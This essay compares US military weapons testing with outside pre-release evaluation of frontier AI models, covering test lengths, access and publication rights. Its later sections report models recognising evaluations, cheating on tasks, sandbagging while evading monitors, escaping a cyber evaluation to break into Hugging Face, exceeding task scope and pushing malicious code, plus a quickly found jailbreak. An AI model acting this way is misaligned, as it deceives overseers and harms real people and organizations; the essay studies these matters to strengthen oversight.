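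Programs also wait for equipment. The tests of THAAD, a missile defense system, needed target missiles, but the agency developing them could not keep up. Two targets failed in 2008 and 2009, which prevented flight tests. More targets would have saved time without weakening the evidence. Old facilities add to the problem. According to DOT&E, much of the Pentagon's range infrastructure is more than 50 years old, and some of it predates the Second World War.

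Some of the delay comes from paperwork, and the test office deserves part of the blame. Service officials told GAO that final approval of test plans sometimes took too long. In some cases the office's action officers had agreed to a plan, but their superiors then rejected it.

### The test office's own counts

In *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*, Gilmore, then director of the test office, reviewed 67 major programs in 2011 that all had long delays, large cost overruns or both. Tests had revealed performance problems in 56 of them, and eight had problems running the tests. Only one program, an Army command system, was late purely because of a test. It waited a year because the unit due to test it had deployed.

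In 2014 the office extended the study to 115 programs on its oversight list that had slipped by at least six months. DOT&E assigned each delay to one or more causes:

| Cause of delay | Programs | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems running the test | 26 | 23% |

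Developmental tests, which the program side controls, revealed problems in 70 of the 87 programs in the first row, so many of these programs would have had faults to fix even without an independent test. In the other 17, only operational testing revealed the problems.

Navy programs were more likely to have trouble running tests (16 of 43) than other programs (10 of 72). Many Navy tests had to wait for ships, targets or the system itself. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, was one of the systems not available in time.

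The test office had an interest in these results. Inside Defense reported that the 2014 count could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The office also decided what had caused each delay. In 2014 it listed a second cause for the Army command system, so its count no longer included any program delayed only by its test.

The categories also favor the testers. When a test reveals a fault, the office attributes the repair time to the weapon, but a program manager might argue that the fault was too minor to justify the delay. The Predator shows that this argument can be reasonable. The count also gives each cause equal weight, whether it delayed a program by one month or three years.

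A delay in these counts also does not always mean that troops waited. The Reaper drone is listed with a delay of more than seven years, but that delay was to a formal production decision and did not affect deliveries. The Army likewise kept buying Patriot missiles without a full-rate production decision. These cases weaken the charge that testing keeps equipment from troops, but they also make the office's figures a poor measure of how long troops waited.

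A second study in 2011 is more persuasive because it came from the acquisition office, which had less reason to defend the testers. After program officials complained, the under secretary for acquisition had a team interview senior leaders in acquisition and testing. According to Gilmore, the team found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or time, though interviews with senior people may miss smaller delays.

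The cost of testing may explain some of the resentment. Across 78 programs, operational testing added an average of 0.65% to the total cost of developing and buying the weapon. Most of that cost falls in a year or two near the end of development, when the program has little money left.

### What GAO learned from disputes

For its 2015 study, GAO asked the services which programs had significant disputes with the test office in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Officials named 42 of the 454 programs the office oversaw, or 9%. GAO examined ten of the most serious cases and found that the office had raised valid concerns in every one. Over the same years, the office formally rejected 14 test documents and approved 620.

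Three disputes involved large costs or delays. One was over the F-35 range upgrades. In another, the office wanted to fire missiles at an uncrewed ship fitted with a new destroyer's radar and combat system, which would cost an extra $320 million to $470 million. The third was over a shock test of the first Ford-class aircraft carrier, in which explosions are set off near the ship to see how well it withstands them. The test could delay the ship's deployment by one to six months, but moving it to the next carrier would postpone the results by five to seven years.

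The services chose the 42 programs, so GAO can't have picked only disputes that made the test office look good. But GAO asked about significant disputes, so its review leaves out cases where a program manager quietly accepted an extra month of testing or the test office wanted a test but decided not to fight for it.

Even in a single program, the causes of delay can be hard to separate. Officials in a new combat helmet program reported about 12 months of delay during testing. The test office had issued new rules shortly before the first test, which forced the Marine Corps to change its procedures. But the helmet also got worse after a manufacturing change and failed a test against small-arms fire. The test office attributed most of the delay to the manufacturing problems and to extra tests that the program chose to run.

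Skipping tests can also delay a program. The Pentagon's database of fingerprints and other biometric data began as an urgent project with no plan for operational testing. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* reports that four attempts to install an upgrade failed between 2010 and August 2013. The last attempt cut important users off from timely, accurate matches. DOT&E then helped the Army plan a proper test, which it completed in 2014, and the upgrade went into service. Program officials told GAO that DOT&E had helped them meet their schedule.

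GAO's 1997 study of 13 weapons is better evidence of what extra testing achieved than of how long it took. GAO found that the test office consistently pushed for more testing, while the services accepted more risk. The Army had made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile, since its first operational test, but wanted to wait until a year into full production before testing it again. The office insisted on a test before full production and had soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a design flaw, which the Army corrected.

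Nearly all of the services' own test commanders supported having an independent office above them, but its influence had limits. The Pentagon approved full production of a tank, a radar aircraft and a transport plane even though the office had reported that none had been shown to be both effective and suitable.

### Making tests faster without weakening them

In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies, and documents from eight weapons programs, with the way leading companies develop products. It described testing as often just the "canary in the coal mine" for a program whose plans were unrealistic from the start. GAO recommended four practices:

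- **Early involvement:** testers help write the acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the weapon, so that contracts give them the data they will need.
- **Iterative testing:** testers try successive versions while engineers can still change the design, starting with the simplest version that would be useful.
- **Digital models:** testers use digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system, and digital threads, which link its design and test data.
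- **User feedback:** a written agreement sets out how troops will contribute throughout testing.

The Pentagon often did not follow these practices. Officials on nearly half the programs said they had not consulted testers about the acquisition strategy. This can cause delays later. Air Force testers, for example, had sometimes waited an extra year while officials negotiated with a contractor for its data and models. Air Force officials also said that testers had traditionally withheld their findings until they had a signed final report, so engineers started repairs later than necessary.

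GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve asked the Pentagon and the three military departments to change their test policies in three ways:

| | Testers help write the strategy | Iterative tests with digital models | User agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon-wide** | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Partly accepted |
| **Air Force** | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| **Army** | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
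| **Navy** | Partly accepted | Partly accepted | Refused |

The Pentagon also accepted the thirteenth recommendation, to require testers' input in its acquisition policy. In all, it accepted seven, partly accepted five and refused one. The Navy said its policy already required programs to work with fleet operators, but GAO did not consider this equivalent to a user agreement. Accepting a recommendation may not change much, since the Air Force argued that its existing policy already met two of the recommendations.

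In its written reply in November 2025, the Pentagon complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. That same month, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight to deliver weapons faster.

GAO's case relies heavily on the example of commercial companies, and GAO did not estimate the costs and savings when the Pentagon asked it to. It does have some evidence from weapons programs. In 2020 it reported that schedules grew by 13.3% in programs that tested a complete prototype by the critical design review, a check before engineers finish the design, and by 43.2% in programs that did not. The early tests may have helped, but programs with simpler technology may also find it easier to build a prototype early.

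Testers can also save time in other ways. *FY 2016 Annual Report* (Gilmore, 2016) describes a Navy radar whose pass-or-fail requirements would have taken hundreds of practice missiles to check. The test office suggested measuring times and distances instead, and the Navy adopted similar measures that needed less testing. The office also advised canceling a planned assessment of an uncrewed mine-hunting vehicle, because the Navy already knew the vehicle was unreliable and could better spend the money on repairs.

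### Integrated testing

In integrated testing, the contractor, the program's developmental testers and the independent operational testers plan events together and share the data. On a single flight, an engineer can check the engine while an operational tester sees whether a typical crew can complete the mission. The final operational test can then be shorter because some of the evidence already exists.

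Finding faults earlier saves the most time. In 2013, DOT&E identified 44 programs with significant problems affecting operational tests. In 12 of them, the problems appeared only in operational testing, although the office thought developmental testers should have found them. In another 10, developmental testers had already seen the problems, but the program went ahead with the operational test.

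One of the 12 was an uncrewed decoy that a plane launches to confuse or jam enemy radar. Every decoy launched in developmental testing navigated accurately enough, but several went off course in operational tests on a more demanding range. Operational testers could have added those harder conditions to the earlier flights if they had helped plan them. But counting the earlier flights toward the final verdict as they were flown would have led the Air Force to overestimate how well the decoy navigated.

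Combining a builder's test results with those from realistic trials can hide poor performance. Suppose a drone must succeed in 90% of its missions. It succeeds in 76 of 80 flights under the builder's control, in good weather with expert crews, and in 14 of 20 flights with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The combined total is 90 successes in 100 flights, so the drone appears to pass even though it succeeds only 70% of the time with ordinary troops.

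Control of the data also matters. GAO reported that when the Air Force tested a radar upgrade for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, the test office insisted on training service personnel to extract the data so that the contractor would not handle it. On another radar aircraft, Joint STARS, the Air Force wanted to record "nothing significant to report" when terrain blocked the radar's view. The test office objected because the crew could not see whether anything was there.

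Working together can also put social pressure on testers. One of the office's action officers described being the only dissenter in a planning meeting of 30 people. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that the office attend such meetings without a vote, to protect its independence. An officer who has spent years helping design a program's tests may also find it harder to call them inadequate.

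Integrated testing was still "the exception and not the rule" in 2016, according to Gilmore, partly because programs rarely have a realistic version of the weapon early enough. To preserve independence, operational testers need to agree to the conditions of a shared test beforehand, watch it, and get the raw data directly. They also need to run some trials of the finished version without the builder's help. They can run fewer of these final trials if the earlier tests were realistic, but if the builder chose only easy conditions, they still have most of their testing to do.

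## How much time and access outside testers get at AI developers

The Pentagon's test office has a legal right to raw data from weapons programs, but outside testers of artificial intelligence mostly depend on what the developer agrees to give them. Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Since late 2025, the published lengths of outside tests have ranged from three working days to two weeks. For many models, companies have published no figure.

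### From training to release

A recent example is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards, while only vetted users can get Mythos. System cards are technical reports on how a company developed, tested and deployed a model (Simula, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company evaluated Mythos and Fable.

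Anthropic saves snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in training. It tests some versions without safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. The tests covered weapons, hacking, automated AI research and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

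The government institutes and outside organizations that test a developer's model, called external evaluators, get access to one or more versions of it. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

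The developer compares the results with the risk thresholds in its own safety policy, decides whether to release the model, and publishes the system card. Anthropic says outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the review says this "results in good decisions" most of the time.

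METR had ten business days with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. It sent requests through an API to the model on the company's computers and could see the model's reasoning. METR ran three evaluations of its own but based its assessment mainly on other evidence, much of it from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It did not set out to check whether Anthropic had applied its own thresholds correctly.

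An independent judgement based largely on the developer's data is still useful, especially when the tester can compare the data with its own results. But if Anthropic had made a mistake in those 212 scores, METR would have had little time to find it.

### Testing times up to 2025

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, but did not say how long each expert had access. The seven-month figure comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's collection of public statements about testing times up to April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is useful but not definitive. It also omits every model without a published testing duration.

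In September 2024, METR had only six days to test o1-preview, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length. In February 2025, it had seven days to test GPT-4.5, and it did most of its testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time some staff and outside groups had for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can save time on existing tests, but it helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for, as seems to have happened with GPT-4.

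METR's time with OpenAI's models then increased. Its work on o3 and o4-mini that April took 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, and tested the model for three weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

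### Releases since late 2025

The table draws on miclchen's list for testing times up to April 2026, and on system cards, METR's reports and press coverage for later models. "Undisclosed" means the system card or the tester's report omits the duration. A dash means the table lacks the detail, though the company may have published it elsewhere.

| Release | Outside testers | Time | Version and access | Publication or effect |
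|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** (September 29, 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each | Early snapshot (UK AISI) | — |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max** (November 19, 2025) | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint on November 4 | METR published a report |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** (November 24, 2025) | UK AISI, CAISI | Eight days (UK AISI), one week (CAISI) | — | — |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** (February 5, 2026) | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research | Three working days (UK AISI), one week (CAISI), undisclosed (Apollo) | Two checkpoints (Apollo) | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
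| **Claude Mythos Preview** (April 2026) | METR, Epoch AI | — | Pre-release snapshot | Anthropic limited the model to selected partners |
| **GPT-5.5** (April 2026) | SecureBio, UK AISI | Eight days (SecureBio) | Two checkpoints (SecureBio) | UK AISI found a flaw, and OpenAI says it fixed it |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (June 2026) | METR | Undisclosed | Final version, a "railfree" version and full reasoning | OpenAI had to approve METR's report |
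| **Claude Opus 5** (July 2026) | UK AISI | — | Simulated networks for hacking tests | — |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** (September 2026) | METR, but not UK AISI | Ten business days | API with visible reasoning | Anthropic printed METR's findings |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (September 3, 2026) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | — | — | — |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** (November 2026) | METR, UK AISI | — | Pre-release version (UK AISI) | Anthropic's card covers both sets of tests |
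| **Gemini 4 Neon** (November 18, 2026) | — | — | — | — |

An online summary titled *METR* names METR and the research group Epoch AI as testers of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that UK AISI tested Opus 5, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes what UK AISI and Apollo Research found in that model.

One outside tester can lose time while another gains it, so an average would hide these differences. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. It did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, but it did test Mythos 5.2. METR's time at Anthropic rose from about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Its time at OpenAI rose from six days to three weeks, then fell to two weeks.

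Most of the testing windows are short by the standards outside bodies have proposed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods, according to miclchen. Another standard, AEF-1, says substantially new systems often need 20 business days. METR had 10 with Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI had three with Opus 4.6. METR's access to GPT-5 could have just met the standard if it continued until the release. A small update to a familiar model may reasonably need less time.

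#### The days between findings and release

Testers also need to finish early enough for the company to act on their findings. METR's evaluation of o1-preview ended three days before OpenAI released the model. METR shared preliminary findings six days before GPT-5 was released and five days before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was.

Testing of Opus 4.5 ended even closer to its release. UK AISI began testing the model on Thursday, November 13, 2025, and continued for eight days. Anthropic released it on Monday, November 24, which left at most one full working day after testing if those were calendar days, and none if they were working days. One day could be enough to tighten a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but not to retrain the model and test it again. Anthropic would have had more time to respond if UK AISI shared findings during testing.

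Anthropic said the outside testing of Sonnet 4.5 was done on "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". This is the clearest published acknowledgement of a rushed outside test, though it doesn't show what the testers missed.

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the model's release, and has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time.

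### What the testers could see and publish

#### Versions and fixes

The version that outsiders test may differ from the one that customers get. In May 2026, a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that, in three of ten attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Anyone who judged the model only by the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated it.

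Safeguards can also change after the test. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around the model's safeguards that works across many kinds of request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

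Six hours of testing were enough to prove that OpenAI's safeguards had a vulnerability, because this took only one success. Showing that the repaired safeguards have no others takes far longer and requires access to the repaired version. Transformer acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust, but argued that the public was left to rely on OpenAI's word and that no developer should make the final decision on release alone.

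#### Reasoning and publication rights

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacks the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents involving the model.

In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR (2026) said they informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

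When a company shares more secret information with testers, their evaluation is likely to be better, but the company can also block publication of more of the evaluation.

Testers can avoid the trade-off with models that anyone can download, because they can take as long as they like and publish everything. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 evaluations from September 2024 to November 2025. Eight were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. However, if testers start only after a model's release, their findings can't delay it.

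#### The missing British test

Anthropic excluded UK AISI from testing Mythos 5.1, so the institute lost access rather than time. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Only American organizations had vetted the model. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out the same week.

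Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organizations and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The British government replied that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". US restrictions may partly explain why UK AISI did not test the model before release, since the Trump administration had imposed an export ban on the previous generation of the model that summer. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that UK AISI was still allowed to test Mythos 5, which the US government had also restricted.

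A government tester who used an ordinary account to test the public version of Fable 5.1 on hacking tasks would mostly have been measuring an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable detects a request related to hacking, it usually passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Fable's performance on these tasks is therefore nearly identical to the older model's.

Earlier cooperation had been much closer. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The researchers' findings led the company to change its defenses. Testers who start after a release can still find faults, but by then people are already using the model.

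### Release pace

Developers now release models so often that an evaluation lasting 20 business days may not finish before the next model appears. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. A single team testing those four models in turn, for 20 business days each, would need 16 weeks. The most recent Google model on miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, which outside testers had for "a number of weeks".

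Anthropic announced at least nine models between early February and mid-November 2026, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one. That is about one every five weeks, so 20 business days would take up four of the five weeks between announcements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks after METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and released two smaller GPT-6 models less than three weeks after Astra.

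Faster releases don't necessarily leave less time for testing, because a company can begin testing one model before it releases another, and several teams can work at once. Many releases are also small improvements, so testers can reuse earlier work, as METR did when it drew on its knowledge of previous models to test Mythos 5.1. But evaluators have limited staff, and Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos 5.1 and Astra within days of each other. An organization invited to test both models would have had to divide its staff or choose one model.

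Development speed also affects how much a company learns from its own employees' use of a model. Anthropic wrote that it had somewhat weaker evidence about the alignment of Mythos 5.1 than of Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. It did not think this significantly changed its overall confidence.

People outside the companies also have to keep up with the system cards that developers publish. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reviewed a 319-page card soon after three others from the same company, and skipped the parts that had changed little. Cards can also contain errors. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, and corrected the health benchmark results on September 22 because it had set up the tests wrongly. OpenAI did not attribute the mistake to haste.

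None of this proves that release dates shortened the outside tests. Companies rarely publish how long they planned a test to last, so outsiders cannot compare planned and actual lengths the way GAO did for one urgent military project. A test might be short because of a deadline, but also because the model was late, the update was small or the tester was short of staff.

### When more time is not enough

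#### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a drone on a test range, an AI model may work out that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic tried to measure how often its models act on the possibility that they are being tested, rather than just consider it, by examining activity inside them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the models look safer,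 or by how much. cheema argues that without this information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

More realistic tests could help much more than longer ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 100 trials would almost certainly catch it. If it suspects a test in 96 of the 100, only four trials could reveal the misbehavior, and the chance of catching it falls to 19%. Testers would need 2,500 trials to restore the original odds. This is a worst case, since few models are likely to be so consistent.

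UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared in simulations of an earlier incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. In one Anthropic test, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1, but this may not be a real improvement if the newer model recognized the test.

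Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, without good grounds, that the people affected by its actions were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

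#### Cheating and hidden reasoning

Some results are uncertain because the model cheats. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by finding hidden answers. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

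More days with the same tasks would have narrowed the statistical error but not settled how to count the cheating. METR instead relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. METR was reassured that the misbehavior was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch and report it. If a later model showed less misbehavior, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide it. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

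Testers rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than UK AISI expected. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When told to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test undetected. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests that instruct the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often overall.

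Even under these conditions, outside tests can reveal faults worth knowing about. According to Futurum Group, UK AISI found that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task even when the limits were explicit.

#### Testers inside the company

Apollo Research proposes putting independent evaluators inside the developer, with deep and lasting access. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about any model:

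- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests found no tendency to do so;
- the model never tried it while in use inside the company;
- monitors would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

An outsider with a finished model and two weeks of API access can help with the second claim and parts of the fourth. The first and third require training records and logs, which extra testing time would not provide. Embedding evaluators inside AI developers is still at an early stage. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a first pilot, announced with OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also become reluctant to criticize it, much like Pentagon testers who help design the tests they later judge.

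### Risks from testing itself

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR afterwards received access to investigate and published its findings in August. OpenAI says it then introduced strict new controls on training and evaluation.

Although UK AISI is independent of the developer, it had a similar problem with its own tests that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Ticong reports that investigators found no real-world harm.

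These incidents could reduce the time and access outside testers get. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring. Such precautions are sensible, but secure tests take longer to prepare, which leaves less time for testing if the release date stays fixed. Isolating a model completely also makes the test less realistic, which may make it easier for the model to recognize as a test.

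### Models that companies keep for themselves

Pre-release testing does not cover a model that a company never releases. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed two internal models it had no plans to release publicly. The company also decided against making Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

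The public can't misuse a model that a company keeps internal, and no launch date cuts its testing short. But employees may use the model to write code and do AI research long before any outsider sees it, often giving it access to the company's own systems. A faulty agent could damage those systems or influence the training of later models.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required its strongest models to go through alignment evaluations before any internal use, and then a period of restricted use before its staff can use them widely. It also monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. These checks come at the right stage, but OpenAI designs and runs them itself.

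According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside these companies, and developers often build the monitors from their own internal models. If an agent and its monitor share a weakness, the company may not notice it. An outside evaluator could check for this by running the monitor on examples of misbehavior that the company has not seen, but only if the company gives the evaluator access.

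According to Mowshowitz, the outside evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If that is right, the gap between the models a company uses internally and those that outsiders have tested could widen even if the company doesn't release models faster.

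## Which lessons carry over from weapons to AI models

Four decades of weapons testing are a better guide to who should control an AI model's test than to how long it should take. The lesson about control carries over because outside testers in both fields depend on the organization whose product they judge. Test lengths are harder to carry over because a weapon usually does a few jobs for trained users, while a general-purpose AI model does thousands of jobs for anyone with an account, and its developer may replace it within weeks.

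### The two settings point by point

| | US weapons | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Who pays the tester** | Congress funds the test office, and each program pays for its own tests | Governments fund their institutes, and companies hire auditors |
| **Who controls the data** | The test office has a legal right to it | The developer decides what to share |
| **Legal mandate** | Applies to major programs, though fast routes avoid much of it | No US statute requires outside tests before release |
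| **Power to delay** | Full production waits for the test office's report | Outside testers have none |
| **Duty to publish** | The office must report to Congress | Companies publish system cards, but testers may need permission to publish |
| **What counts as a pass** | The weapon works for typical users in realistic conditions | The model stays below risk thresholds that its developer wrote |
| **How often the product changes** | Usually every few months or years | Often every few weeks |
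| **Ease of withdrawal** | Slow once the military has bought a fleet | Fast on the developer's computers, impossible after a public download |
| **How far one failure spreads** | Usually one unit or one type of equipment | Potentially every user of the model at once |

The test office mainly tests whether a weapon does its job, while AI evaluators mainly test whether a model could cause serious harm. Ruling out a rare harm takes far more trials than showing that a weapon usually works.

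A tester's independence depends more on who can replace the tester than on who pays. The manager of a weapons program can't replace the test office with a friendlier one, but an AI company that hires its own auditor can choose a different one the next year.

### Where the comparison holds

Release dates for AI models, like delivery dates for weapons, are often set for reasons other than testing. Replicator's deadline was set in a speech, and an AI developer's dates depend heavily on its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outside testers who ask for 20 business days are asking for four weeks, two-thirds the length of that delay.

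A company can still postpone training or a release. Anthropic has moved the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January to improve its security and the models' alignment. According to Constantin, it has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Postponing protects testing better than compressing the work does, but for now it depends on the company's own judgement.

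People in both fields also tend to be optimistic about fixing problems later. The Navy never ran the tests it had postponed on its mine-hunting equipment, and the Air Force repaired the Global Hawk without a full retest. AI developers can make repairs much faster. Somebody independent still has to check those repairs, but UK AISI could not properly do this for GPT-5.5's safeguards.

The military record is most useful for what it shows about testers' access. The test office had the legal right to examine Boeing's own flights of the MQ-25 and reject them as evidence. METR had no comparable right when it relied heavily on Anthropic's data for Mythos 5.1. AI testers may also worry that they won't be invited back if they ask for too much. No public evidence shows that Anthropic left UK AISI out of the same round of tests for that reason, but the company was free to exclude it.

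### Where it breaks down

Large sample sizes slow AI tests less than weapons tests. At two flights a week, 299 drone flights without a failure take almost three years. A tester can run 299 copies of a model side by side and often finish within hours, though if the tasks are nearly identical, those runs may amount to only a few independent trials. Outside testers mainly need time to design new experiments, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6, and to make sense of strange results. Running more copies of the model doesn't shorten that work much.

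Developers can also correct or switch off a model that runs on their own computers, whereas the Navy expected to take years to remove its anti-torpedo system from carriers. Being able to withdraw a model is a real argument for releasing it earlier, much as the low price of a Predator made it easier to risk one. But withdrawal doesn't undo harm that has already happened, and developers can't take back a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) once people have downloaded them.

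Millions of users will also find faults that testers miss. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have only about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public has ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day, and someone may report it within hours. This works well for minor faults, such as a wrong answer about train times. But if the fault lets someone get help with a biological weapon, a single occurrence could do great harm, and the user who finds it is unlikely to report it.

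Urgency is a weaker excuse for limiting testing at AI companies than in the military, because customers can keep using an old model while they wait for a new one, whereas soldiers waiting for a jammer may have no protection against roadside bombs. With releases about every five weeks, a four-week test would usually leave customers with a model only a couple of months old. Urgency is most justified in computer security, where defenders may need a strong model before attackers get one. Anthropic addressed this by giving Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which is closer to fielding a few prototypes than to equipping the whole army.

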